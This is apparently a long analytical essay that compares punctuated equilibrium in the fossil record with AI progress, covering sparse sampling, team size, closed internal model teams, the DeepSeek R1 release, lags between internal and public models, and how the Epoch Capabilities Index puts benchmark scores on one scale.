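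They started from the biologist Ernst Mayr's account of how species form. A small population at the edge of a species' range becomes isolated. It adapts to the different conditions there, changing most while it is still small, and eventually its members can no longer breed with the parent species. If the new species does well, it spreads, sometimes into its ancestors' territory, and then changes little. A fossil collector digging in that territory finds the old species in layer after layer and then, suddenly, the new one.

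Eldredge's own example was a trilobite, *Phacops rana*, which lived in the seas that covered much of North America in the Middle Devonian, more than 380 million years ago. Its eye lenses formed vertical columns, and nearly all members of a population had the same number.

| Stage, oldest first | Columns in the interior seas | Columns in the eastern basin, around New York |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Cazenovian | 18 | 18, with some animals losing one |
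| Upper Cazenovian | 18 | 17 |
| Tioughniogan | 17 | 17 |
| Taghanic | 15 | 17, with one variable population |

Animals with 17 columns had lived in the east for a whole stage before they reached the interior, but a collector who worked only in the interior would report two sudden changes. Similarly, a developer may have a model for months before releasing it. The evidence for the changes themselves comes from two samples, both from a small area and a short span of time.

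Such events are brief and local and involve few animals, so collectors miss them. For AI, brevity is the smallest of these problems. If a species takes 5,000 years to change and a collector has one sample every 100,000 years, there is a 5% chance that a sample falls within the change. If a developer takes six months to scale up a new method and outsiders test the best public model every two months, three rounds of tests fall within the change. All three still miss it, because the new method is being used only in internal models. An evaluator with inside access can test those models, much as a collector allowed to dig in the east can search where the change happened.

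In Eldredge and Gould's other example, the mistake is to read separate branches as a single lineage. Gould studied the last 300,000 years of a land snail's history on Bermuda and concluded that similar-looking offshoots had split from the main stock four times. Yet when he plotted the three eastern offshoots by age, one measurement of the shell's opening rose steadily, as if each had descended from the one before. Observers of AI can make the same mistake with the public frontier, which joins record-setting models from different companies. A smooth line through those records does not show that any one company progressed smoothly.

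### When a sudden event looks gradual

Sparse sampling can also make a sudden jump look gradual. In 1982 the palaeontologists Philip Signor and Jere Lipps pointed out that the last known fossil of a species is almost never the last animal that lived. The gap between the two is likely to be longer for rarer species. So if a catastrophe kills a hundred species in one day, their last known fossils will lie at many different depths below the layer that marks the catastrophe, and the extinction will seem to have taken a long time. Palaeontologists call this the Signor-Lipps effect.

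First appearances have the same problem in reverse, since the first known fossil is almost always later than the first animal. Suppose a new AI model has ten skills that its predecessor lacked, and people outside the company have a one in four chance each month of properly testing any given skill. On average, they will have found 2.5 of the skills after one month, 4.4 after two, 6.8 after four and 8.2 after six. A chart of their discoveries would look like steady progress, even though the model had every skill on the day of its release.

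AI testers have an advantage over palaeontologists because they can run a new test on last year's models, provided the developer still offers them, and find out when a skill first appeared in public. If the older models fail all of a set of ten tests, each for a different skill, and the new model passes all ten, the skills first appeared in public together. Anyone who can use the models can do this, but it identifies only the first public model with a skill, and an unreleased model may have had it earlier.

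The spacing of samples matters too. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions*, a simulation study, notes that neighbouring samples in a rock face may be less than a thousand years apart or more than half a million, even if they are evenly spaced in the rock. Similarly, AI models released at equal intervals may be separated by different amounts of development, because the delay before release varies.

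An unusually clear record of evolutionary change comes from a lake where the sediment formed a countable layer every year. In *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, Gene Hunt, a palaeontologist at the Smithsonian Institution, describes about 5,000 fossil stickleback, a small armoured fish, sampled there at intervals of 250 years. The fish lost much of their armour, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hunt found that a model of adaptation towards a new optimum fitted this pattern far better than random drift. With coarser sampling, he notes, the same curve would have looked like a jump.

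Coarse sampling can help with noise, however. *Through Time and Across Traits* explains that a weak but persistent push produces a series that looks like noise over short intervals and like a trend over long ones. If a score gains one point per step on average, with a standard deviation of three, it falls over about 37% of single steps but only about 9% of 16-step stretches. An observer who looks at every release will therefore see many reversals that are only noise, while one who waits for the trend to become clear will learn of a jump late.

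### What biologists still dispute

Eldredge and Gould admitted that they were biased towards their own theory, and that fossils alone could not show whether it or gradual change was correct. For decades, palaeontologists looked at the same fossils and reached opposite conclusions. Hunt responded by replacing verbal descriptions with statistical models and testing which model best fitted each fossil series.

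In 2007 he did this for 251 series of measurements from 53 lineages, including plankton, molluscs and mammals. Only 5% were best described as moving steadily in one direction, while 46% showed stasis, fluctuating around a fixed value, and 49% were random walks, in which each step is as likely to go up as down. In two larger compilations, from 2015 and 2016, 9% and 12% of series showed steady directional change, and 38% and 34% showed simple stasis. So steady directional change is rare, as Eldredge and Gould said, but the long stability they described accounts for less than half of the cases.

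Individual cases can be very hard to classify. Hunt reanalysed a trilobite series that another author had used as an example of gradual change. A model with one sudden jump received 51% of the statistical support, a random walk 37% and steady change 12%. This favours a jump only slightly and is weak evidence for one. Observers of AI often have no more data points than the trilobite series provides, and they are under more pressure to reach a conclusion.

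The claim that most change happens when species split has weaker support, because few studies have measured change within species and between them in the same group. The standard example was *Metrarabdotos*, a genus of tiny colonial sea animals, which Gould praised lavishly. According to the University of Oslo, a team there corrected problems in the original method and no longer found any evidence of punctuated evolution in the data. Lieberman and Strotz (2025) still defend the theory. In *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, they reviewed 15 years of studies and found "continued validation". They argue that some critics define stasis too narrowly by excluding fluctuations that produce no net change. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define stasis, but a different definition would not restore the evidence from *Metrarabdotos*.

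The most important criticism for applying the theory to AI concerns small groups. Mayr and others thought a tiny founding population could change quickly because chance has more influence on its genes, which might disrupt a stable genetic system. *Punctuated equilibrium is dead; long live the Modern Synthesis* (Why Evolution Is True, 2021) replies that biologists have repeatedly reduced populations to as few as two individuals and have never seen even the beginning of a barrier to interbreeding. These experiments are short by evolutionary standards, but they are the most direct test so far, and biologists have mostly abandoned Mayr's mechanism.

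A small isolated population can still evolve quickly if its environment favours new traits. The biologist Douglas Futuyma suggested that local populations adapt all the time, but that interbreeding with their neighbours usually erases those adaptations. Splitting into a separate species makes them permanent. On his account, isolation makes change more likely to last, but no faster. Biology therefore gives very little support to the expectation that small AI teams will make faster progress because they are small.

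### Project teams and minicomputer makers

*Approaches to Macroevolution* criticises the use of "punctuated equilibrium" as a label for sudden change in anything from languages to education policy. The label also caught on in research on organisations, and some of that research is careful enough to be judged separately from the biology.

In the 1980s the management researcher Connie Gersick followed eight project teams from their first meeting to their last, over projects that lasted from a week to six months. Each team settled on an approach almost immediately and kept it until about halfway to its deadline. It then dropped old habits, took in ideas from outside and made rapid progress. The timing depended more on the deadline than on how much work the team had finished. Gersick later saw midpoint transitions in laboratory groups that had an hour for a task.

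Gersick's 1991 synthesis compared theories of change from six fields: adult development, groups, organisations, the history of science, evolution and physical science. In each she found long periods when a stable underlying structure permits only small adjustments, and short upheavals in which the structure itself changes. A pattern general enough to fit all six fields makes few predictions about any one of them. Her studies of teams are more specific, and suggest that an outsider who sees no progress halfway through a project should not conclude that there will be none. They are less informative about AI laboratories, where many projects have no fixed deadline and outsiders seldom know when one began.

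Romanelli and Tushman (1994), in *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, tested whether companies transform in short bursts by studying the histories of American minicomputer makers. They counted a transformation as revolutionary if a company's strategy, structure and distribution of power all changed within two years. A large majority of transformations met that definition. Small changes did not add up to a transformation. Transformations were associated with major changes in a company's environment and with the arrival of a new chief executive.

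These triggers are public, so an outsider could watch for them at an AI company. But a company can reorganise itself completely without improving its technology. Two years was also a short time for minicomputer makers, but if the time horizon of AI models doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about a hundredfold in that time. A change that Romanelli and Tushman would call sudden could therefore span half a dozen generations of models.

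The evidence for the organisational theory was also limited for a long time. In 2005, *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation* noted that, apart from the minicomputer study, nobody had tested the theory's central claim on a large sample of companies over time. Brown and Eisenhardt (1997), in *The art of continuous change*, studied six computer companies and described successful ones that changed continually, by running low-cost experiments and moving to new products on a regular schedule. AI developers that release a model every few months look more like these companies than like a firm that changes little for ten years and then transforms itself.

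### A new use for an old technology

Research on whole industries is more useful to an observer. Anderson and Tushman studied cement from 1888, glass from 1893 and minicomputers from 1958, in each case up to the early 1980s. A breakthrough in these industries opened an "era of ferment", when rival designs competed until one became standard. Most of the technical progress they observed happened during these eras, and the breakthrough design never became the standard. For AI, this suggests that the first model to use a new method is a poor guide to how capable later models using it will be. The pattern also fits AI progress after September 2024, when the faster rate of improvement soon mattered more than the initial step.

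Daniel Levinthal, a professor of management, asked in 1998 how a technology can seem to arrive overnight when engineers have worked on it for decades. He borrowed the idea of speciation from biology. In his account, a technology "speciates" when people apply it to a new use. The device may hardly change at first, but the new users judge it by different standards and may have much more money to spend on it, so it then develops quickly and in a different direction.

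His example was wireless communication. Heinrich Hertz built equipment to detect electromagnetic waves in a laboratory, where he needed good measurements. Guglielmo Marconi and others turned much the same equipment into a telegraph, which had to work over long distances. Sending a voice required a continuous wave, which the early spark transmitters could not produce, so engineers working on wireless telephony turned to new components. Broadcasting then created a mass market. Radio seemed to the public to appear suddenly in the 1920s, but each step had grown out of equipment that already existed for another purpose.

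Levinthal's account is based on a single technology that he knew had succeeded, so it can't show how often a new use leads to rapid progress. It is still the most practical of these ideas for an outside observer, because the events it points to are often public. When a developer moves an existing model into a field with its own standard of success and a large budget, tests designed for the old use may miss any rapid progress that follows, just as Hertz's measurements would have been a poor guide to how far Marconi could send a message.

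### The argument from human evolution

A different argument from biology is that a jump could be very large. Humans and chimpanzees differ in only a little over 1% of the DNA letters that can be matched up between them, and their lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago. Yet humans have built cities and flown to the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools such as sticks for catching termites. If such a small genetic change made such a large difference, a modest adjustment to a nearly human-level AI system might also produce an enormous leap.

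AI Impacts discusses a version of this argument based on the short evolutionary time rather than the genetic distance, and makes two objections that apply to both versions. First, evolution selected for short-term survival and reproduction, not for the things humans now excel at, and by that standard early humans may not have been much better than other apes. If evolution had been selecting for physics or engineering all along, there might have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were rather like humans but somewhat worse at both. Second, it is unclear how much of human success comes from individual intelligence. Language lets people pass on what they learn, so a small difference between individuals could become a huge difference between societies.

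The history of language models supports the objection about selection. Developers optimised for human tasks and produced a long series of intermediate systems that could write a passable paragraph, then a short program, then a large piece of software, with no leap comparable to the one from termite sticks to rockets. The objection about culture is less reassuring. If thousands of copies of an AI system began to share what they learn, they could achieve much more without any copy becoming smarter, and a benchmark that tests one copy at a time would not detect the change.

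A related argument is that a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so perhaps more computing hardware brings disproportionate gains. AI Impacts replies that if this were a cheap way to improve, developers would already be fully using it, unless the opportunity to use more hardware had only just appeared. It knew of no particular reason to expect that. The early reasoning models turned out to be the one clear example of such an opportunity, but their gain of about a year's progress is far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a person.

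People anatomically like us lived some 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. An observer who judged early humans by their effect on the landscape would have missed them for most of their history. AI spreads faster than farming did, but its economic effects can still lag behind its capabilities.

### Eras chosen after the fact

In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) apply the fossil theory directly to AI. They argue that AI goes through long periods of stasis broken by rapid transitions. They divide the field's history since 1943 into five eras. The latest era began with the transformer in 2017, and they divide it into four epochs, separated by GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1.

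They also propose a test that could, in principle, find a transition as it happens. It uses the share of total use, *p*, that each AI system has in each setting, and calculates the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ p ln p

Entropy is high when use is spread over many systems and low when a few dominate. A transition occurs when entropy rises faster than a critical rate. Baciak and colleagues describe this as an early-warning system, and write that entropy rose far faster than the critical rate when ChatGPT launched and when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. But they never set a value for that rate or calculate entropy for either event.

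Even with good data, the test would miss some obvious transitions. If ten systems each had 10% of the market, H would be 2.3. If a new version of one of them then took 91%, leaving 1% for each of the others, H would fall to 0.5. The test would miss this takeover because it detects only rises in H. It would also miss a swap between two systems with 90% and 10% of the market, because H would be the same before and after.

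The test also measures use rather than capability. Baciak and colleagues themselves say that ChatGPT was not primarily a technical advance. When DeepSeek-R1 matched o1 on several tests at a reportedly much lower cost, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day. Investors had changed their beliefs about cost and about Chinese developers, but the best capability available to the public had barely changed.

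Baciak and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their eras after the fact, calling their scheme "necessarily retrospective" and a matter of judgement. The details confirm this, since their abstract includes the DeepSeek release among the events that began an epoch, while the main text begins the last epoch with o1, four months earlier. They also argue that transitions are speeding up because the interval from GPT-3 to o1 was less than half of that from AlexNet to the transformer, but those intervals were about four and a quarter years and a little under five, respectively. The current era has already lasted longer than the one before it. It contains more turning points partly because they divided recent history more finely.

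Their best numerical evidence is an analysis of ECI scores that found a break around April 2024, when progress rose from about 8 points a year to about 16. This is good evidence that the slope changed, but 8 points a year is not stasis. The break also came five months before o1, the boundary they had chosen. They explain this by comparing it to the small fluctuations that precede a physical change of state. If the break had come five months after o1, they could have called it a consequence of o1. An observer can't use a theory that fits either result to decide when to raise an alarm.

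A fairer test would set the rule for finding a boundary first, then apply it to data that weren't used to write it. Until someone does this, the eras are a reasonable way to organise a history of AI but a poor basis for forecasting.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Isolation is the feature of evolution that carries over best to AI development, but only in its role of hiding change from observers. A developer's internal models are as cut off from the public as a population on a remote island. In biology, isolation also keeps interbreeding from diluting a population's differences. But AI researchers usually gain from exchange with others, because they can adopt good ideas and ignore bad ones. Secrecy can therefore slow progress while hiding it, so evidence that a team is isolated is of little use in judging how fast it is moving.

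Outside observers of AI, like fossil collectors, work from sparse and uneven samples. But most of the animals that collectors missed are lost for good, while an AI developer has dated records of its training runs and test results and can show them to an evaluator years later. Someone with access to those records could therefore settle whether an apparent jump had built up gradually, even though more fossils may never be enough to settle the same question about a trilobite.

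The comparison starts to fail with stasis, which is normal for a species but would be strange for AI. Most fossil measurements wander or fluctuate, and only a small minority move steadily in one direction. Scores for the best public AI models nearly always rise, partly because the best score to date can't fall and partly because researchers are trying to raise it. If scores stayed flat, an observer would have reason to ask whether developers had stopped making progress or stopped releasing their improved models.

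Unlike a population of snails, researchers also have goals. People who expect a method to work apply for budgets, hire specialists and order equipment before they have results, and some of them talk about it. Outsiders watching AI can therefore get early warnings that have no equivalent in the fossil record, because nothing comparable precedes a mutation. Goals also make it easier to guess where progress will come, since developers concentrate on skills they can measure or sell.

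Copying weakens the analogy further. An animal species rarely acquires a useful trait from a distant relative, but a company can study a rival's product, read its papers or hire its staff. DeepSeek-R1 appeared four months after o1-preview. If a jump at one developer soon leads to similar jumps at others, outsiders who were unsure about the first result quickly get more evidence. Copying can also mislead them about where the jump started, because the first company to release a method may not have invented it.

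A few snails can found a new species on 200 metres of ground, but a leading AI model needs large data centres, which few organisations own or can afford to rent. An unknown group at the margins of the field could have an important idea but would struggle to turn it into the world's best model unnoticed. DeepSeek is only a partial exception, because although its training run reportedly cost less than $6 million, it had a trading firm behind it and had already released several models. An outsider looking for something like Mayr's isolated population should probably start with small teams inside the large developers, because those teams can work out of sight and still use the company's computers.

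## How small closed teams change what outsiders can see

People who expect the next jump to come from a small hidden team usually believe that small teams make more than their share of large advances and that outsiders are slower to notice an advance when a closed team makes it. These beliefs need separate evidence, because a team can be hidden without making fast progress.

### Team size and disruptive research

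The best-known evidence that small teams make the large advances comes from citations. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. The version *Nature* published in 2019 covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

They scored each work by how later authors cited it. If later papers cite a work but none of the sources it drew on, it has displaced its predecessors, and they call it disruptive. If later papers cite it together with those sources, it has developed existing ideas. The formula is

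D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later works that cite only the work itself, B is the number that cite both it and at least one of its sources, and R is the number that cite only its sources. D runs from −1 to 1.

Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained among the same scientists working in teams of different sizes. But the pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mostly at conferences, which the journal-only database did not cover. Small teams with funding from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones.

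In October 2026, Huang and Xie disputed the finding in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They argue that D falls as a paper's reference list gets longer, and that larger teams cite more. For example, suppose R is zero and each source on a paper's list has a 5% chance of also being cited by any later paper that cites that paper. With 10 sources, about 60% of those later papers cite none of them, and D is 0.2. With 30 sources, only 21% cite none of them, and D is −0.57, even though the two papers may be equally original.

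Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as single authors' lists, and the relationship between team size and disruption reversed. They then proposed a measure that compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure also ranks a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original measure.

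Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. Wu also co-wrote the original study. They point out that on the new measure, a source with fewer than half as many citations as the paper can never count against it. Most sources have few citations, so a long reference list raises the average. For example, a Nobel-winning 1995 experiment that extended an earlier result from rubidium atoms to sodium scores −0.55 on the original measure and +0.61 on the new one. When Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists, those by larger teams were still more likely to be among the least disruptive 5%.

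That comparison shows that large teams do more work that strongly develops existing ideas, but not that small teams do more disruptive work. Each side has found a plausible fault in the other's measure, so neither measure is currently good evidence about team size. Even a settled answer would be of limited use to an observer of AI, because citations track ideas rather than capability. A developer that scales up a known method may produce a large jump in capability that D would class as development.

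### Partly isolated groups

Another argument is that isolation protects unusual ideas from being abandoned too early. Fang, Lee and Schilling tested this with a simulation in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010). They had described the simulation in more detail in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks* (2006).

In the simulation, 280 people try to answer 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. They start with random answers, or none, and each is linked to six others. In every round, each person finds which of their contacts are doing better than they are and, for each question, has a 30% chance of adopting the majority answer among those contacts. In harder versions, the questions come in bundles, and people score on a bundle only if they get every answer in it right.

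Fang and colleagues then varied how many links ran between groups. When the groups were nearly isolated, people learned slowly and finished with the worst answers. When all the links were random, they learned fastest but settled too early on answers that were only fairly good. They did best in the long run when about 10% of the links crossed between groups.

The simulated people can only copy one another, so the model cannot show how quickly a real team would have a new idea. It does suggest that a team benefits from being partly separated from its colleagues but suffers if it is cut off. Partial separation describes a research group inside a large AI company better than a lone start-up. But links in the simulation work in both directions, while a secretive AI team can read everyone else's papers without publishing its own. Secrecy may therefore harm such a team less than the simulation implies.

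### What a small team can do with little computing power

Small teams can achieve a lot with a model that someone else has trained. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford University took an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained it further on 1,000 worked problems. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the result beat o1-preview on some competition mathematics. But the solutions came from a Google model, so the team depended on two large companies for its most expensive inputs.

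Building a competitive model from scratch is much harder. The start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1 on computers spread over several countries. It scored 100 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November 2024, when the best public model scored 137. Funding helps, but not immediately. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, raised about $2 billion in its first year. In July 2026, its best model scored 150, about the same as GPT-5 eleven months earlier.

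Even if a small independent team finds a new training method first, a large developer can apply it to a stronger base model.

### What isolation hides

The belief that closed teams are harder to observe is better supported. Outsiders normally learn about a developer's progress from its papers, staff, customers and rivals, and isolation can cut off all four sources.

Papers reveal a method and roughly when its inventors had it. Papers by small teams are less useful because few people notice them at first. Papers by one or two people scored four times as high as those by teams of ten on an index of delayed attention used by Wu and colleagues. An absence of papers can also be informative, but only if the researchers used to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a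 bomb.

A small team is less likely to leak because it has fewer people who might change jobs or talk to friends and reporters. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of revealing it each month. The chance that someone reveals it within six months is 26% if ten people know and 95% if a hundred do. Large developers do leak; for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates.

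Customers try a model on work that its developer did not choose. Without them, the developer decides which results outsiders see, and an impressive demonstration may be the best of a hundred attempts.

Rivals often match a new capability within months, which gives outsiders a second, independent result. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. But rivals learn a lot from a public release, including that the capability is possible. If a model stays internal, they may not start trying to match it.

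### Three kinds of closed team

How much of this a team can hide depends on who runs it.

| | Small independent company | Closed group inside a large developer | State project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | What it can afford to buy or rent | The developer's own | Potentially as much as a large developer's |
| Papers | Often, to attract staff and investors | Few on current work | Probably none |
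| People who know | Tens or hundreds | Perhaps tens, among thousands of colleagues | Possibly thousands, bound by secrecy laws |
| Customers | Needs them, or new investors, before its money runs out | None of its own, but the developer's other products sell as usual | None |

A small company can hide a breakthrough well for a while, but it has a strong reason to reveal it because it needs money. A state project has no such reason and could stay secret longest, but it has to be large, and the chips and electricity it needs are hard to conceal.

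A closed group inside a large developer avoids both problems, because the company's ordinary products help pay for its computers and give it cover. Mills gives the example of an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The public couldn't use the model but learned what it could do from the proof. If the company had kept the proof secret too, only its staff and perhaps an evaluator with inside access would have known.

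### DeepSeek in January 2025

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the usual example of a small company that surprised the world. The table lists its releases alongside OpenAI's, with scores Epoch AI calculated later.

| Date | Event | ECI score | Best public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes a reinforcement learning method that it later uses for R1 | – | 126.2 to 126.5 |
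| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 and describes its cheaper design | 124.6 | 127.6 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-mini and o1-preview | 136.6 and 135.8 | 136.6 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek lets the public try a preview of R1 | – | 136.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI makes o1 available to developers | 142.7 | 142.7 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, with a report that includes its training cost | 133.1 | 142.7 |
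| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 139.7 | 142.7 |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia loses about $589 billion in market value | – | 142.7 |

R1 scored 3 points below o1, or about two and a half months of progress at 14 points a year, so the frontier did not jump. But R1 was a jump for DeepSeek, whose models had improved by about 13 points a year between V2 and V3 and then gained 6.6 points in 25 days. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a jump of about five months of progress. The gain was almost exactly the same size as o1-mini's four months earlier, as one would expect if DeepSeek had worked out much the same method.

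Investors were surprised that a Chinese company with a modest budget had come so close to its rivals, but much of the evidence was already public. Anyone could have tried the preview of R1 two months before the market fell. In its report on V3, published a month before the fall, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. V3 was also competitive with better-known models, scoring 94.1 on a combined measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outsiders could not have known how good the finished R1 would be, but they had reason to expect a strong reasoning model from DeepSeek.

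DeepSeek is therefore a poor example of what a closed team can hide. It published its methods and let anyone download its models, but most investors were not paying attention. If it had not released V3 and the preview, R1 would have appeared 15 points above its last public model, with far less warning.

DeepSeek's later record fits the argument about computing power. None of its later models that Epoch AI scored came as close to the frontier on release as R1 did. The gap was 5 points in May 2025, 12 in April 2026 and 7 in August 2026. A shortage of computing power is probably part of the reason, though the scores alone cannot show this.

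### How far ahead internal models are

The DeepSeek case involved models the public could use. For internal models, outsiders also have to allow for the delay between training and release. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later.

The evidence for 2026 is less direct. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between mid-February and mid-March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a summary of the report, none of these models was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by 19 May. If that is right, any large lead they had over publicly documented models in mid-March was gone about nine weeks later. But a developer can document a model without releasing it, so customers may have waited longer for access to similarly capable models.

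The lead seems to have grown by the autumn. In November, Mills's sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones, and reported a debate about keeping future models internal permanently. Their account suggests a large gap, but the sources were anonymous and didn't quantify it. The Riemann proof makes their account more believable, at least for mathematics.

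*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, as saying that Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. Productivity rose so much that the company moved some of its plans forward by six months. Sottiaux has a product to promote, and the six months are an estimate of what early access was worth, not of how long the lag lasted.

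### Months or capability

People often disagree about the gap because some measure it in months and others in capability. Epoch AI gives both figures for open-weight models, which have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Another Epoch AI estimate is three months, or 7 points. Yet at a rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months rather than four.

The figures can differ because record scores increase in steps, and because the frontier can rise faster than its long-run trend for a few months. R1 came out only 34 days after o1, the first model to beat R1's score, but it scored 3 points lower, a gap equal to two and a half months of progress.

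To estimate when a hidden capability will become testable, an outsider needs to know how many months a developer's public models lag behind its internal ones. The gap in capability matters more for judging what a hidden model could already do, and it depends on how fast the developer is improving. Patel (2026) points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that the same delay hides more capability when progress speeds up.

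| Release lag | Hidden progress at 14 ECI points a year | Hidden progress at 28 ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 21 |

Measuring the gap by time horizon gives a similar result. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month lag means the internal model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the public one can. If it doubles every 1.8 months, they are 3.2 times as long.

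The release lag also hides a speedup just after it begins, when outsiders most need to see it. Suppose a developer's rate of progress doubles today and its release lag stays at three months. For the next three months, its public models will still come from the slower period, so the public score will rise at the old rate while the gap between its internal and public models grows from 3.5 points to 7. Outsiders can start to detect the change only after those three months.

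Patel expects the lag before release to grow. Before a release, a developer has to build safeguards and interfaces, deal with lawyers and cloud companies, and train the model for tasks such as making slides, which its own researchers may not need. This work slows its research. The developer might also fear a political reaction if each release threatens more jobs. But a developer that holds back its best model risks losing customers to a rival that does not. Frequent releases are weak evidence that the lag is short, because a developer can release a model every month after holding each one for half a year.

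A growing lag between internal progress and public release could hide an acceleration completely. Suppose internal progress doubles to 28 points a year, and the lag starts at three months and grows by half a month every month. After a year the lag is nine months, so the newest public model dates from three months after the acceleration began. The internal score has risen by 28 points but the public score by only 10.5, less than the 14 it used to gain each year. The gap between them has grown from 3.5 points to 21, and anyone who watched only public scores would think progress had slowed.

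Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a newly trained model to help build a better one. Patel would also require the public to have had the model for at least 90 days before the developer could use it for that purpose. Outsiders could then test each model before it contributed to its successor, although a developer could still keep a model to itself as long as it did not use it to help build a better one. Patel would also allow the released version to refuse advanced machine learning research, which would prevent outsiders from directly testing the ability most relevant to whether AI was speeding up its own development.

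## How to test public benchmark scores for a break in the trend

Public models may trail internal ones by months, but their scores are the easiest evidence of capability for an outside observer to check. Anyone can download the data behind Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and run the same statistical tests as a professional evaluator. Testing for a break takes five steps, and a poor choice at any of them can produce a false break or hide a real one. The steps are choosing benchmarks, putting models on one scale, deciding which releases count, fitting trends with and without a break, and checking those fits on later data.

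### Choosing the benchmarks

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if they get some of its questions right and some wrong. Epoch AI therefore looks for benchmarks that the best models have not saturated, and adds older, easier ones to cover a wider range of difficulty. It scores a model only if the model has results from at least four benchmarks. Developers may publish only their flattering results, so Epoch AI also runs tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

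A benchmark score can depend as much on how the tester runs the model as on which model it is. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports an extreme case from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The foundation that operates the benchmark recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard software for connecting models to the puzzles, but 99.9% with a different adapter. Comparing an older model's score from the standard setup with Astra's 99.9% would overstate the model's improvement, because part of the gain came from the software.

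The mix of subjects also affects the result. Anson Ho and colleagues, who set out the statistics behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Their method also uses only each benchmark's average score, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. If benchmark writers favour a subject, progress in it can look like general progress.

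### Putting models on one scale

Ho and colleagues assume that one equation describes every result:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. It is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, and low when the questions range from easy to very hard. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%.

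This equation lets us compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose every benchmark has a slope of 1, and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. Its capability then equals that benchmark's difficulty, and we can set both to zero. A newer model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2, since σ(2) = 0.88. It also scores 12% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 4. If a third model is run only on the hard benchmark and scores 50%, its capability is 4. We can compare it with the old model because the newer model was run on both benchmarks. Real benchmarks have different slopes, so linking two of them requires at least two shared models of different capability, and more if the scores are noisy.

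Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the values whose predictions came closest to all the scores at once. The data cannot determine the scale's zero or its unit, because adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points.

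Because the computer estimates everything together, new results can change old scores. In an Epoch AI table whose newest model dates from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In the September 2026 data, they scored 153.1 and 153.3, reversing their order. An observer should take all the scores from one download and never add a new score to an old table.

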